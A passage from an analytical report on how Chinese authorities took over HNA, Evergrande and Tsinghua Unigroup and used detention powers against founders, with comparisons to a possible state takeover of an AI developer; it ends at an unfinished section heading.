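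On 29 February 2020 the airline group HNA announced a joint working group led by Gu Gang, chairman of Hainan Development Holdings, the province's investment company. Liu and Sito reported in *HNA seeks help from Hainan government* that the working group also included representatives of the civil aviation regulator and China Development Bank, a major state policy bank.

HNA said the group would "fully assist" in reducing the company's risks, according to ch-aviation's *China's HNA Group to restructure debt with Hainan govt*, but the group did more than assist. Gu became HNA's executive chairman, which let him give managers orders as their superior. Mingtiandi, a property news site, reported that a second state official also took a leading position on the board. When HNA elected a new Party committee in 2021, Gu became its head and Chen was no longer a member, according to the South China Morning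 Post's *HNA's key decision-making body leaves out Chen Feng's name*. Chen remained HNA's chairman but no longer ran the company.

The working group spent most of 2020 establishing what HNA owned and owed, and finished by January 2021. It found that debts exceeded assets by more than 600 billion yuan. Audits also uncovered undisclosed dealings with companies tied to relatives of Chen and Wang, which had been winning HNA contracts since the early 2000s, according to Caixin's *HNA Co-Founder Jailed as Curtain Falls on Debt-Fueled Empire* (2025).

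HNA's ownership had been unclear. The chief executive, Tan Xiangdong, said in a 2017 interview that two individuals had held a 29.5 percent stake "for us" before HNA moved it to a charitable foundation in New York. Cole (2021) recalls the interview in *HNA Chairman, CEO Detained as Restructuring Enters Home Stretch* and notes that many people believed HNA's foundations shielded the holdings of Chen and his associates.

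The audit greatly weakened the owners' position. If HNA's liabilities exceeded its assets by 600 billion yuan, its shares were worthless. The dealings with relatives also exposed its executives to prosecution.

### The reorganisation of HNA

Gu's team could run HNA, but only a court could cancel debts or shares. On 29 January 2021 HNA said that creditors had applied for its reorganisation, and the Hainan High People's Court accepted the case on 10 February, according to Bird & Bird's *HNA Restructuring*.

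In March the court approved a step called substantive consolidation, which pooled the assets and debts of HNA and 320 affiliates as if they were a single company. Suppose that one affiliate has assets of 80 million yuan, another has 20 million, and each owes 100 million:

- Treated separately, the first could pay its creditors 80 percent and the second could pay 20 percent.
- Pooled, the two have 100 million yuan for debts of 200 million, so every creditor receives 50 percent.

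Consolidation therefore hurts creditors who were careful to lend to the stronger affiliate. The accounting firm EY, one of the administrators, defends the decision in *How an insolvent travel industry giant got back on track*, citing the cost and complexity of separating such interconnected businesses. Establishing which affiliate owned what would have been difficult and might have taken years of lawsuits.

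HNA's three listed companies had reorganisation plans of their own. Yicai Global's *Debt-Laden HNA Gains Chinese Court Approval for Restructuring Plan* gives the debts of each part:

| Part of HNA | Debts (yuan) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hainan Airlines | 161.3 billion | Liaoning Fangda gained control in December 2021 |
| HNA Infrastructure (airports) | 95.2 billion | Hainan Development Holdings gained control in December 2021 |
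| Ccoop (wholesale and retail) | 33.2 billion | No investor had put in the necessary money when the court approved the plan |
| The 321 pooled companies | 746.7 billion | Creditors became the owners and receive payments from a trust |

About 90 percent of creditors backed the plans in October 2021, according to Estates Gazette's *HNA Group restructuring offers path for Evergrande*, and the court approved them on 31 October. Liaoning Fangda, a little-known private steelmaker, agreed to put 41 billion yuan into the airline business, according to Caixin's *Who Gets What in HNA's Complex Bankruptcy Restructuring* (2021). Reuters' *China's HNA restructuring plan approved by creditors* (2021) gives 38 billion yuan for Hainan Airlines and ten other HNA companies.

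The sale of the airports looks less independent, because the same official, Gu, was in effect on both sides. He chaired the buyer, Hainan Development Holdings, and also led the working group and ran HNA. However, creditors and the court approved the deal, and a province has an obvious interest in its own airports.

The creditors of the airline and airport companies kept minority shares in them, according to EY. The creditors of the 321 pooled companies did worse. Those companies had assets of 253.2 billion yuan, or 34 percent of their debts. Their creditors received rights to future payments from the trust, and how much they eventually get depends on what the assets earn or sell for. HNA completed the reorganisation in April 2022.

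### The owners of HNA

The shareholders received nothing, and on 15 September 2021 Chen and the others signed documents cancelling their shares. Nine days later police detained Chen at a hotel in Sanya, Hainan, and took away Tan. Gu told a meeting of more than 2,700 Party members, officials and staff representatives about the detentions, and HNA announced that its operations were stable and the reorganisation was on schedule.

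The state did not need to detain Chen to gain control of HNA, since Gu had been running it for a year and a half. The threat of prosecution may well have made the shareholders more willing to sign, but their refusal would probably have made little difference, because the court could have approved the plan anyway.

A court sentenced Chen to 12 years in prison for embezzlement, breach of trust and fraudulently obtaining loans. It also fined him 221 million yuan and confiscated 40 million yuan of his property. The Hainan High People's Court upheld the sentence on 10 September 2025, and his term will end in 2033, when he will be 80. Two other former executives, Sun Mingyu and Bao Qifan, each received three and a half years for breach of trust.

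### Guangdong's officials at Evergrande

Hui Ka Yan, known in Mandarin as Xu Jiayin, founded Evergrande in 1996 and made it, for a time, China's largest developer by sales. The company built more than 1,300 projects in 280 cities, according to The Straits Times' *China Evergrande founder sentenced to life in prison for 'heinous crime'* (2026). It borrowed from banks, bondholders, suppliers and ordinary savers. In 2020 Beijing began restricting developers' borrowing, and Evergrande could no longer refinance its debts.

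On 3 December 2021 Evergrande warned that it might not be able to honour a $260 million guarantee. A missed payment could have let other lenders, including the holders of its $19.2 billion of dollar bonds, demand early repayment, according to Caixin's *China Dusts Off Proven Playbook After Evergrande Warning* (2021). Guangdong officials summoned Hui that evening. The province then said that, at Evergrande's request, it would send a working group to press the company to deal with its risks, strengthen its internal controls and keep operating normally (Global Times' *Three Chinese regulators offer reassurance of overall controllability* reproduces the statement).

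Three days later Evergrande set up a seven-member risk management committee. Only Hui and the chief financial officer came from Evergrande. Four others came from companies with state owners: Guangdong Holdings, owned by the province; Yuexiu Group, owned by the city of Guangzhou; the broker Guosen Securities; and China Cinda, a central state company that buys bad debts. The seventh was a partner at a law firm.

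The working group told Evergrande's management to report to it directly, according to Caixin's *State-Dispatched Risk Managers Arrive at Evergrande* (2021). A company vice-president, Xiao En, handled daily operations. So Guangdong had access to the company's finances and could tell managers what to do. But its legal position was weaker than Hainan's at HNA, where an official had become executive chairman. Hui was still Evergrande's chairman and controlling shareholder, and he chaired the new committee, with the Guangdong Holdings executive as co-chairman.

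### Homes before bondholders

Chinese developers usually sold apartments before building them, so Evergrande owed homes as well as money. *As China Evergrande teeters, Beijing steps in* describes how many developers were struggling in late 2021 to finish apartments they had sold and to pay their workers. The central government made finishing these homes a priority under a policy called *bao jiaolou*, or guaranteed delivery. Guangdong's statement mentioned only normal operations and social stability, but both required finishing homes, since building is a developer's normal business and buyers without homes were the people most likely to protest.

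For foreign bondholders, this policy made an already weak position worse. They had lent to the group's offshore companies, which owned mainland subsidiaries, which in turn owned the land and buildings. An offshore parent receives money from a subsidiary only after the subsidiary has met its own obligations. Take a subsidiary with a half-built housing project:

- The finished project will bring in another 500 million yuan from buyers.
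- Completing it will cost 350 million yuan, and the subsidiary owes local banks and builders 200 million.
- The project is 50 million yuan short, so nothing is left for the parent or its bondholders.

The parent might have received some money if the subsidiary could have stopped building and sold the land, but officials who wanted the homes finished were unlikely to allow that.

### Hui's conviction and the liquidations

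Police took Hui away in 2023 and held him under residential surveillance, a form of custody short of formal arrest. Attempts to restructure Evergrande's debts failed, and in January 2024 a Hong Kong court ordered the listed parent to be liquidated. Later that year a mainland court accepted a liquidation application against one of Evergrande's main subsidiaries.

Hui pleaded guilty in April 2026. On 20 August the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court sentenced him to life in prison and ordered the confiscation of all his personal property. According to Xinhua's *恒大集团、恒大地产、许家印等案一审宣判* (2026), the court found that between 2016 and 2021 he and his companies had inflated assets, hidden debts, fraudulently raised money from the public and used bribes to gain control of financial institutions. It also found that he had embezzled company money in the form of dividends. On the same day courts in Shenzhen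 sentenced 56 other people, including Hui's two sons, to terms of up to 18 years.

The court fined Evergrande Group 8.82 billion yuan and Evergrande Real Estate, also known as Hengda, 7 billion. The Straits Times identifies Evergrande Group as the company listed in Hong Kong, but China Economic Review's *China sentences Evergrande founder to life imprisonment* (2026) calls both companies mainland subsidiaries. The second version is almost certainly right, because Xinhua names a mainland limited company. The fines should therefore not reduce what the Hong Kong liquidators can distribute. The court said that, on the mainland, compensation for victims takes priority over the fines and the confiscation.

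A day after the verdict, a court in Guangzhou accepted a case to liquidate Evergrande Real Estate. A branch of Guangzhou Rural Commercial Bank had applied for the liquidation, arguing that the company was insolvent, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court accepts Evergrande's liquidation case* (2026). It will take years to determine how much mainland creditors recover.

Evergrande's liquidators in Hong Kong had raised $435.9 million by October 2026, against claims of about $46 billion, according to AsiaOne's *China Evergrande liquidators recover 1% of debt claims* (2026). They had sold aircraft, club memberships and 96 artworks, and were asking an American university to refund $2 million of a donation. They hoped to make a first payment to creditors in the first half of 2027. They had taken control of more than 100 subsidiaries, but thought the chance of recovering assets from the mainland ones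 was remote.

The liquidators' best hope is a lawsuit against Evergrande's former auditor, PwC. They want 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) from its Hong Kong and mainland firms, and in August 2026 a judge refused to release PwC International from the case, according to China Economic Review's *PwC to face trial relating to Evergrande collapse* (2026). Collecting the full amount would cover almost 19 percent of the claims before costs. The liquidators are also challenging an agreement between Hong Kong's securities regulator and PwC, which they say leaves creditors HK$1 billion worse off (Yiu, 2026, *China Evergrande liquidators seek judicial review of SFC agreement with PwC HK*).

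Hui had received more than $7 billion in dividends from Evergrande over about a decade, roughly 16 times what the liquidators had raised. The court's confiscation order left him with none of that money, at least formally.

### Why HNA found buyers

In October 2021 the Financial Times suggested that HNA's reorganisation could be a blueprint for Evergrande, according to a summary in Estates Gazette. A month earlier, Cole had suggested that Hui might be detained, as Chen had been. Hui was later detained, but HNA's reorganisation was never a good model for Evergrande, mainly because the two companies had such different assets.

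HNA owned an airline with planes, routes and trained crews that could earn money again after the pandemic. Once the court had reduced its debts, a buyer could put in 41 billion yuan and expect a working business. A buyer of Evergrande would have acquired hundreds of building sites in a falling market, along with the duty to finish apartments that customers had already paid for. HNA's rescue also depended heavily on investors. The same working group and court handled its retail company, Ccoop, but had not secured the money it needed by the time its plan was approved.

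Geography also helped at HNA. One provincial court handled all four HNA cases, and the provincial government wanted to save its main airline. Evergrande's projects were spread over 280 cities, where each local government cared most about its own unfinished homes. Evergrande's parent was an offshore company that had to answer to foreign bondholders in a Hong Kong court, over which Guangdong had no authority.

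Guangdong might have done better if it had removed Hui in 2021, as Hainan had sidelined Chen. An official in charge could have stopped money from leaving the group and started a mainland reorganisation before the property market fell further. But the official would still have had to find a buyer for Evergrande.

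## The rescue of the chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup

Tsinghua Unigroup is the closest precedent in strategic technology for what could happen to a Chinese AI developer, because much of its value lay in its engineers. The group owned companies that made phone chips, memory and network equipment. It defaulted on its bonds in November 2020, and a Beijing court put it through a bankruptcy reorganisation. In July 2022 a consortium of state-backed funds took ownership after investing 60 billion yuan. Five days later the authorities detained Zhao Weiguo, the businessman who had run Unigroup since 2009.

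### A university and a private investor

Tsinghua University owned 51 percent of Unigroup through a holding company, and Beijing Jiankun Investment Group owned the other 49 percent. Zhao held 70 percent of Jiankun, which gave him an economic interest of about 34 percent in Unigroup.

Zhao had studied electronic engineering at Tsinghua and started his career at Unigroup before moving into energy and real estate, according to *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (Qin, 2025). He founded Jiankun in 2005 and bought into Unigroup in 2010. Qin calls this a controlling stake, though the term describes his influence better than his shareholding.

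Unigroup therefore counts as state-owned under any definition based on majority shareholding, yet a private investor managed it. This fits Milhaupt and Zheng's argument that the state has a weak hold on its own companies. Because the state held a majority, a court could later treat money Zhao took from Unigroup as state assets, with serious consequences for him.

### Chipmakers bought on credit

Under Zhao, Unigroup's assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, mostly through acquisitions:

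- In 2013 it bought the chip designers Spreadtrum and RDA Microelectronics for 16.2 billion yuan. It merged them into UNISOC, which became mainland China's largest independent supplier of mobile phone chips.
- In 2015 it paid Hewlett-Packard $2.5 billion for 51 percent of H3C, which makes servers and network equipment.
- In 2018 it bought Linxens, a French maker of chip connectors, for €2.27 billion.

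Unigroup also tried to buy the American memory maker Micron for $23 billion in 2015, and it expanded into finance, energy and education, as the South China Morning Post reported.

After the Micron bid failed, Unigroup helped build a Chinese competitor. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) opened in Wuhan in July 2016 to make NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and computers. Unigroup paid 19.7 billion yuan for a 51.04 percent stake, according to *长江存储冲刺IPO* (Juzuiniao Dawang, 2026). The national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, held 24.1 percent, and two state investors from Hubei province together held about 25 percent. Work on YMTC's technology began before Zhao was involved, since the company inherited a research team that Wuhan Xinxin, a local state-backed chipmaker, had formed in 2014.

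Zhao paid for long-term investments with short-term loans. Unigroup owed 156.7 billion yuan in mid-2020, more than half of it due within a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's Semiconductor Rise, Tsinghua Unigroup Bankruptcy Restructuring Process*. The company had to repay or refinance that portion by mid-2021, but its chip businesses did not generate enough cash to do so.

Lenders had tolerated this partly because they expected Tsinghua University to support the company. But the university began to withdraw in 2018 as part of a reform of university-owned businesses. Unigroup could not issue new bonds from March 2019, and it defaulted 20 months later.

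### The auction

Unigroup was short of cash, but its accounts showed 296.6 billion yuan of assets and 202.9 billion of liabilities at the end of June 2020, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Investors Beat Out Alibaba for Unigroup* (2021). Unlike HNA, it qualified for reorganisation because it could not pay its debts on time, not because its liabilities exceeded its assets. The court ordered the proceedings in July 2021.

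Unigroup's managers wanted one investor for the whole group rather than separate buyers for its parts. In December 2021 a consortium led by two Beijing investment firms, Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, beat a group led by Alibaba. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that people saw the rescue as a matter of national security. That may have counted against Alibaba because it has an offshore parent and foreign shareholders.

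Creditors with more than 90 percent of the outstanding claims backed the plan on 29 December, and the court approved it in January 2022. The plan still needed antitrust and national security reviews. The buyers missed the 31 March deadline for the last 14.6 billion yuan, but Unigroup's administrators said the next day that all 60 billion had arrived, according to Caixin's *Bankrupt Unigroup Gets $9.4 Billion to Advance Restructuring* (2022).

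This money was far less than the group's liabilities, so creditors could not all receive cash. They received about $8.9 billion in cash and exchanged other claims for shares, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Tsinghua Unigroup completes debt restructuring, ownership change*. Dividing the cash by the liabilities would understate what creditors recovered, because the plan covered only the parent and six subsidiaries, and other parts of the group kept paying their own debts.

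An offshore subsidiary had issued $2 billion of bonds with Unigroup's guarantee, and the Beijing court proceedings dealt only with the guarantee. Liquidators had to restructure the bonds separately under foreign law, as their legal adviser White & Case explains.

### State money behind the buyers

On 11 July 2022 all of Unigroup's shares passed to Beijing Zhiguangxin Holding, which the consortium had created the previous November. The holding company had registered capital of 54.9 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup Completes Bankruptcy Reorganization* (2022). Li Bin, who controls Wise Road, joined Unigroup's leadership on the same day. The new owners also appointed new directors, supervisors and general managers, according to their law firm, Fangda.

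The market research firm Yole Group calls these owners, Wise Road and JAC, state-owned, whereas Caixin calls them private equity funds with state backing. Caixin's description fits their structure better, because in a Chinese investment partnership a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply most of the money. A private manager can therefore run a fund whose capital comes mainly from cities and provinces.

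Zhiguangxin has 12 shareholders, according to a draft prospectus from Unisplendour, the listed subsidiary that owns most of H3C. Wise Road is the general partner of four of them, whose names suggest links to Guangzhou, Chengdu and Wuhu, a city in Anhui province. None of the 12 can control Zhiguangxin's board or shareholders' meeting, alone or together with the others.

Some of the money came from a private company, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, which invested 9.8 billion yuan through its Shanghai-listed subsidiary, according to eeNews Europe's *Tsinghua Unigroup buy-out keeps Unisoc alive with Foxconn tie*. That was about a sixth of the purchase price.

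The state's role is much clearer at YMTC. Local media reported in early 2022 that it would go to Hubei Science & Technology Investment Group, one of its original state shareholders, rather than to the new holding company. Sixteen state shareholders now own about 96.6 percent of YMTC's parent. They include:

- a Hubei company owned by the province's finance department, the city of Wuhan and the high-tech zone where YMTC has its factory, with about 26 percent
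- a Wuhan company with the Big Fund and the same zone among its owners, with about 25 percent
- investment arms of China's five largest state banks, with 0.61 percent each, according to China Economic Weekly (2026).

The second of these companies was YMTC's largest shareholder at its founding, so it appears to be Unigroup's old holding vehicle under a new name and new owners. The few private investors include a maker of walnut drinks, which holds just under 1 percent.

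The authorities therefore seem to have treated the parts of Unigroup differently. Professionally managed funds with both state and private money took over the phone chip and server businesses, while state bodies took direct ownership of the memory factory, which was the most expensive part to build and arguably the most strategically important.

### Zhao's objection and conviction

Zhao strongly opposed the plan, which left Jiankun and the university with nothing. His objection seemed reasonable from the accounts, which had shown a surplus of about 94 billion yuan 18 months earlier. But part of that surplus presumably belonged to other investors in subsidiaries such as YMTC and H3C, of which Unigroup owned only about half. The rest depended on what the acquisitions were still worth.

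China Economic Review reported that Jiankun changed its position at the creditors' meeting and voted for the plan. Continuing to oppose the plan would probably have achieved as little as it would have at HNA.

The authorities detained Zhao on 16 July 2022, together with his business partner Li Luyuan and a former Unigroup co-president, whom they later released. As with HNA, the state did not need the arrest to complete the transfer, though fear of arrest may have influenced Jiankun's vote.

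The investigation may have had little to do with Zhao's protest. It was part of a wider crackdown on corruption in the chip industry centred on the Big Fund, according to Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025).

On 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin province convicted Zhao of three offences. It found that between 2018 and 2021 he had let Li's companies cheaply buy property that Unigroup should have bought, which cost the state 470 million yuan. He had also given profitable business to associates and overpaid their companies for construction services, which cost 890 million yuan. He had made a listed company lease projects to Li's company too cheaply, which lost 46 million yuan. Some of the dealings involved a campus built for YMTC.

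The court sentenced Zhao to death with a two-year reprieve, a sentence normally commuted to life imprisonment if the prisoner commits no further crimes. It also confiscated all his personal property. The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence* mentions only a fine of 12 million yuan, but this seems to be an additional penalty for the two lesser offences. Zhao had pleaded guilty, and the court gave him credit for surrendering voluntarily and cooperating.

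The crimes for which Zhao was sentenced caused losses of about 1.4 billion yuan, less than 1 percent of Unigroup's liabilities in 2020. These losses were too small to explain the company's collapse, which resulted from its borrowing.

### The businesses under new owners

The group, now called New Unigroup, is on a "less ambitious path" than under Zhao, according to Xiao in *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*, but it is still buying chip companies. In January 2026 its listed chip designer, Guoxin Micro, announced a plan to acquire a company from 14 sellers, including several semiconductor investment funds. A later valuation report identifies the target as WeEn Semiconductors. Guoxin Micro classed the deal as a related-party transaction, meaning that people on both sides have ties that could distort the price, so such conflicts still need watching after Zhao's replacement.

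Unisplendour has published the fullest accounts. The table combines figures from its 2026 share-sale prospectus and a supporting letter from the broker China Securities (2026):

| Unisplendour | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion yuan) | 77.3 | 79.0 | 96.7 |
| Net profit (billion yuan) | 2.10 | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| Cash flow from operations (billion yuan) | −1.86 | 2.44 | 3.49 |
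| Liabilities as a share of assets | 54% | 82% | 82% |

Unisplendour, whose products include AI servers, increased its sales by a quarter in two years. But its profit fell, and its liabilities rose sharply after it bought another 30 percent of H3C in 2024. It now wants to raise up to 5.41 billion yuan by selling new shares. Of this, 3.39 billion would pay for more H3C shares, 1.62 billion would repay bank loans, and only 0.4 billion would buy research equipment. Unisplendour also funds research from its revenue, so the 0.4 billion is not its whole research budget. The plans show that the new owners, like Zhao, have used a lot of debt to buy companies.

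YMTC has done better. Its parent's revenue rose by almost 40 percent to 63.2 billion yuan in 2025, and its profit excluding one-off items more than doubled to 13.3 billion. In August 2026 the Shanghai exchange accepted its application to raise 33 billion yuan for better production lines and research. Staff, including the chairman, Chen Nanxiang, and the chief scientist, Huo Zongliang, own about 1.3 percent through six partnerships, which gives them a financial reason to stay.

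Xi'an UniIC, which designs DRAM memory chips, has changed owners several times. It began in 2004 as part of a research centre of the German chipmaker Infineon, according to He Yupu's *紫光国芯拟IPO 将加码存储芯片研发* (2026). It then belonged to Qimonda, Infineon's memory spin-off, until Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009. The Chinese company Inspur bought the Xi'an team, Unigroup acquired it in 2015, and Zhiguangxin became its ultimate owner in 2022.

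In 2026 UniIC, a chip design business that had survived two bankruptcies among its owners, applied to list in Beijing and raise 1.15 billion yuan, mainly for a new generation of memory. It expected revenue and profit to rise sharply in the first half of the year.

### Did the research suffer?

It is therefore reasonable to argue that China can replace a technology company's owner without damaging its research. The businesses kept operating, at least two are growing quickly, and new money is going into memory technology. There is no sign of the collapse that might have followed if the subsidiaries had run out of cash in 2021.

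The evidence supports the claim that the engineering businesses survived, but not that their research was unharmed. Sales are a poor measure of research, because a chip sold in 2025 may depend on work that engineers did years earlier. The memory industry has also been booming, which would have raised sales at YMTC and UniIC under almost any owner. None of these figures shows how many engineers left during the 20 months between the default and the change of ownership, or which projects the group delayed or dropped.

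Unigroup was also easier to take over than an AI developer would be. It was a holding company, so the new owners could replace its leaders while engineers at UNISOC or H3C kept the same employer. Zhao chose what to buy and how to pay for it, while others ran the laboratories. The founder of an AI start-up may own much of the company and also direct its research, so removing the founder could mean losing the chief researcher. A developer inside a large group such as Alibaba would be more like UNISOC, because the state could replace the group's leaders without changing the research team.

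The state also had advantages at Unigroup that it would often lack elsewhere. It already held a majority through the university, and the default gave a court grounds to cancel Zhao's stake. Even so, the change of ownership took a year from the court's order. The flash memory business could withstand that delay with support from state shareholders, but an AI developer could fall well behind its competitors in a year.

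## Detaining owners and other pressure on founders

The authorities held Wu Xiaohui for eight months before regulators took over Anbang, but they detained Zhao Weiguo five days after he lost Unigroup. Under Chinese law, a detained owner keeps the company's shares, though someone else has to run the business. But an owner in custody cannot lobby, move assets or hold out for a better price. Jack Ma's surrender of control over Ant Group suggests that a founder may give way without being detained.

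### The legal powers

| Measure | Who authorises it | Longest period | Access to a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal detention | Police, but prosecutors must approve a formal arrest | 37 days before the decision on arrest | Within 48 hours of a request |
| Residential surveillance at a designated location | A city police chief, since June 2025 | 6 months | Within 48 hours, except in national security and terrorism cases |
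| *Liuzhi* | The leaders of a supervision commission, plus the commission above for city and county cases | 8 months, or 14 if investigators find another serious crime | None |
| Exit ban by a supervision commission | A commission at provincial level or above | None stated | Not restricted |

Criminal detention is the ordinary police power. Wuhan police used it in 2026 to hold Ai Luming, founder of the Dangdai conglomerate, on suspicion of illegally taking deposits from the public. His group had run out of cash five years earlier, according to Caixin's *Dangdai Founder Ai Luming Detained as Probe Into Debt Crisis Widens* (2026).

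*Liuzhi* is harsher. The 2018 Supervision Law introduced it to replace the Party's informal system for detaining its own members. The law is mainly about officials. The National People's Congress' *Supervision Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) lists civil servants, managers of state companies and others with public duties as the people supervision commissions oversee. Private founders usually fall outside these groups, but Article 24, in the Chinese text that Zhu and Wei (2024) reproduce in *Supervision Law (Amendment)*, also allows the commissions to hold anyone suspected of paying bribes or joining in an official's crime. This exposes many founders, because they need land, loans and licences from officials.

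The amendment that took effect in June 2025 more than doubled the longest possible detention, from six months to 14:

- The commission can hold a suspect for three months, and for three more in special circumstances.
- If the suspect faces ten years or more in prison, the National Commission of Supervision can approve another two months, for a total of eight.
- If investigators at provincial level or above discover another serious crime, the National Commission can restart the original six-month limit once.

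The commission must tell the family and employer within 24 hours, unless it thinks this would obstruct the investigation. Lawyers had sought access for years, but the amendment kept the rule that bars them until prosecutors charge the suspect, the South China Morning Post (2024) reported. Cells typically have no windows and the lights stay on, according to The Economist's *The sinister disappearance of China's bosses* (2025). Many Chinese legal scholars doubt that the system is constitutional, because Article 37 of the constitution gives the power to authorise arrests to prosecutors and courts (*Criticizing Supervisory Detention of China* (2021) summarises the argument).

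Founders may face pressure even after their release. The amendment created an order to remain available for investigation, which can last 12 months and forbids the suspect to leave the city without permission. A founder who has returned to work could therefore still need approval from the commission that detained him to travel to meet investors.

Residential surveillance at a designated location is a police power to hold suspects outside their homes. The police can use it in national security and terrorism cases, or when a suspect has no fixed residence in the area, which is often true of executives they have brought from another province. The campaign group Safeguard Defenders estimated that the authorities had held more than 57,000 people this way since 2013, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Holds Thousands Annually in Incommunicado Detention to Get 'Confessions'*.

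The June 2025 rules require video recording and forbid interrogation inside the detention facility. They followed several scandals listed in Caixin's *China Tightens Rules on Controversial Detention System* (2025). Xing Yanjun, a gaming company executive, was found hanged in one of these facilities in April 2024. Eight months later, the authorities dropped the case for lack of evidence of a crime.

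An exit ban is milder than detention, but it can last much longer. Article 33 of the Supervision Law allows exit bans on suspects and people connected to them. It sets no fixed time limit, though the commission must lift a ban it no longer needs. Police and courts can also impose exit bans, and courts can do so in commercial disputes. Courts can also put debtors on a blacklist that bars them from flying or taking high-speed trains within China. The Economist found that courts added some 200,000 people to the blacklist in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about 17,400 in all of 2019.

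### Bao Fan, Ye Jianming and Sun Dawu

Bao Fan founded China Renaissance, the investment bank that brokered several of the largest mergers among Chinese internet companies. In February 2023 the bank announced that it could not reach him. Ten days later it said he was cooperating with an investigation. The bank's former president, Cong Lin, had already been in custody for months. The bank could not get its accounts audited, and trading in its shares stopped for 17 months.

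Bao resigned as chairman and chief executive in February 2024, officially for health and family reasons, and was reportedly freed in August 2025. The authorities have never publicly explained the case. When Bao was detained, *liuzhi* was limited to six months, so he must have been either moved to another form of custody or held past the limit. The state did not take his company, and he remained its largest shareholder. Investigators seem to have wanted information more than control of the bank.

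In 2017, Ye Jianming's energy company, CEFC, agreed to pay about $9 billion for 14 percent of the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Chinese authorities detained Ye in early 2018, and within weeks a company owned by the city of Shanghai was reportedly running CEFC. The Rosneft deal collapsed that May, the state-owned group CITIC took over much of CEFC's European business, and a Shanghai court declared CEFC bankrupt in 2020. Prosecutors at the trial of a former Party secretary of Gansu province said that Ye had bribed him. No trial of Ye himself is publicly known.

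CEFC depended on short-term borrowing, and lenders had little reason to renew their loans once its chairman had disappeared. Detention can therefore cause a weak company to collapse before anyone has proved wrongdoing by its owner.

Sun Dawu is the clearest case of a founder whose politics counted against him. He ran a large farming group in Hebei province, spoke up for human rights lawyers, and was in a land dispute with a neighbouring state farm. In November 2020 police detained Sun, his wife, his sons and many of his managers, and officials took over the group. Police kept Sun under residential surveillance at a designated location for about five months before formally arresting him.

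In July 2021 a court sentenced Sun Dawu, the founder of Dawu Group, to 18 years in prison for offences including illegal fundraising and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge often brought against government critics. In 2022 a newly formed buyer acquired the group's companies at a court auction for about 686 million yuan. The police had detained Sun's family and the senior managers together, so nobody was left to run the group or organise its defence.

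### Ant Group and Jack Ma

Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of Alibaba, was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It planned to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a world record. On 24 October its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai in which he accused Chinese banks of having a "pawnshop" mentality and regulators of stifling innovation. On 2 November four financial agencies summoned him and two Ant executives, and regulators published draft rules for online lenders. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

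The draft rules would have changed Ant's business considerably. Its platforms had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans, but only about 2 percent of that was on its own books, and banks and investors carried the rest. The rules required an online lender to fund at least 30 percent of any loan it made jointly with a bank:

- On a joint loan of 10,000 yuan, Ant's share would rise from 200 yuan to 3,000.
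- If all 1.7 trillion yuan had been joint loans, its share would have risen from 34 billion yuan to 510 billion.

Investors who had bought shares relying on the prospectus would have had good reason to complain, so the regulators had a reasonable case for delay. The timing suggests that the speech mattered too, because regulators had known for years how Ant lent money and had approved the listing only weeks before.

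Jack Ma is not known to have been detained. He stayed out of public view for almost three months, and Ant Group negotiated with the regulators for more than two years. It agreed to become a financial holding company under central bank supervision and moved its consumer lending into a licensed subsidiary. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou later took a 10 percent stake in that subsidiary.

In August 2021 the Party's discipline commission also detained Hangzhou's Party secretary, Zhou Jiangyong, who was known for promoting the city's technology companies. The case came during the crackdown on internet firms, and state media coverage of it prompted widespread speculation, according to Fortune (2021).

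In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control. He had held 53.46 percent of the votes through a small company that managed two partnerships, which together owned just over half of Ant. Under the new arrangement ten people, including Ma, would vote independently, and his share of the votes fell to 6.2 percent, though he kept his economic interest. That July regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan and declared most of the problems solved. A share buyback the same month priced the company at roughly a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

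Ant's change in voting rights was formally voluntary, as the company said, but Ant could not lend or list its shares without approval from the agencies that wanted changes. An AI developer that offers a chatbot to the public similarly depends on the internet regulator, CAC.

### Before or after the company

| Owner and company | Detention | Loss of the company | Timing of the detention |
|---|---|---|---|
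| Xiao Jianhua, Tomorrow Group | January 2017 | Takeover of Baoshang Bank, May 2019 | 28 months before |
| Wu Xiaohui, Anbang | June 2017 | Takeover, February 2018 | 8 months before |
| Ye Jianming, CEFC | Early 2018 | State-appointed management, about March 2018 | Weeks before |
| Sun Dawu, Dawu Group | November 2020 | Officials in charge at once; auction in 2022 | Same time; well over a year before the sale |
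| Hui Ka Yan, Evergrande | September 2023 | Liquidation order, January 2024 | 4 months before |
| Chen Feng, HNA | September 2021 | Official in charge from 2020; shares cancelled, September 2021 | More than a year after; 9 days after he signed away the shares |
| Zhao Weiguo, Unigroup | July 2022 | Transfer of shares, July 2022 | 5 days after |
| Bao Fan, China Renaissance | February 2023 | Kept his shares; resigned, February 2024 | 12 months before he resigned |
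| Jack Ma, Ant Group | None known | Gave up voting control, January 2023 | No detention |

The order seems to depend on whether the state could take control of the company without first detaining its owner. At HNA and Unigroup, a working group or a court already controlled the company, so the owner's arrest could wait. Xiao and Wu held their companies through nominees, so investigators detained the two men first and worked out the ownership later. The table leaves out founders who complied early and kept their companies, so it does not show how often the threat of detention works.

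### How many executives

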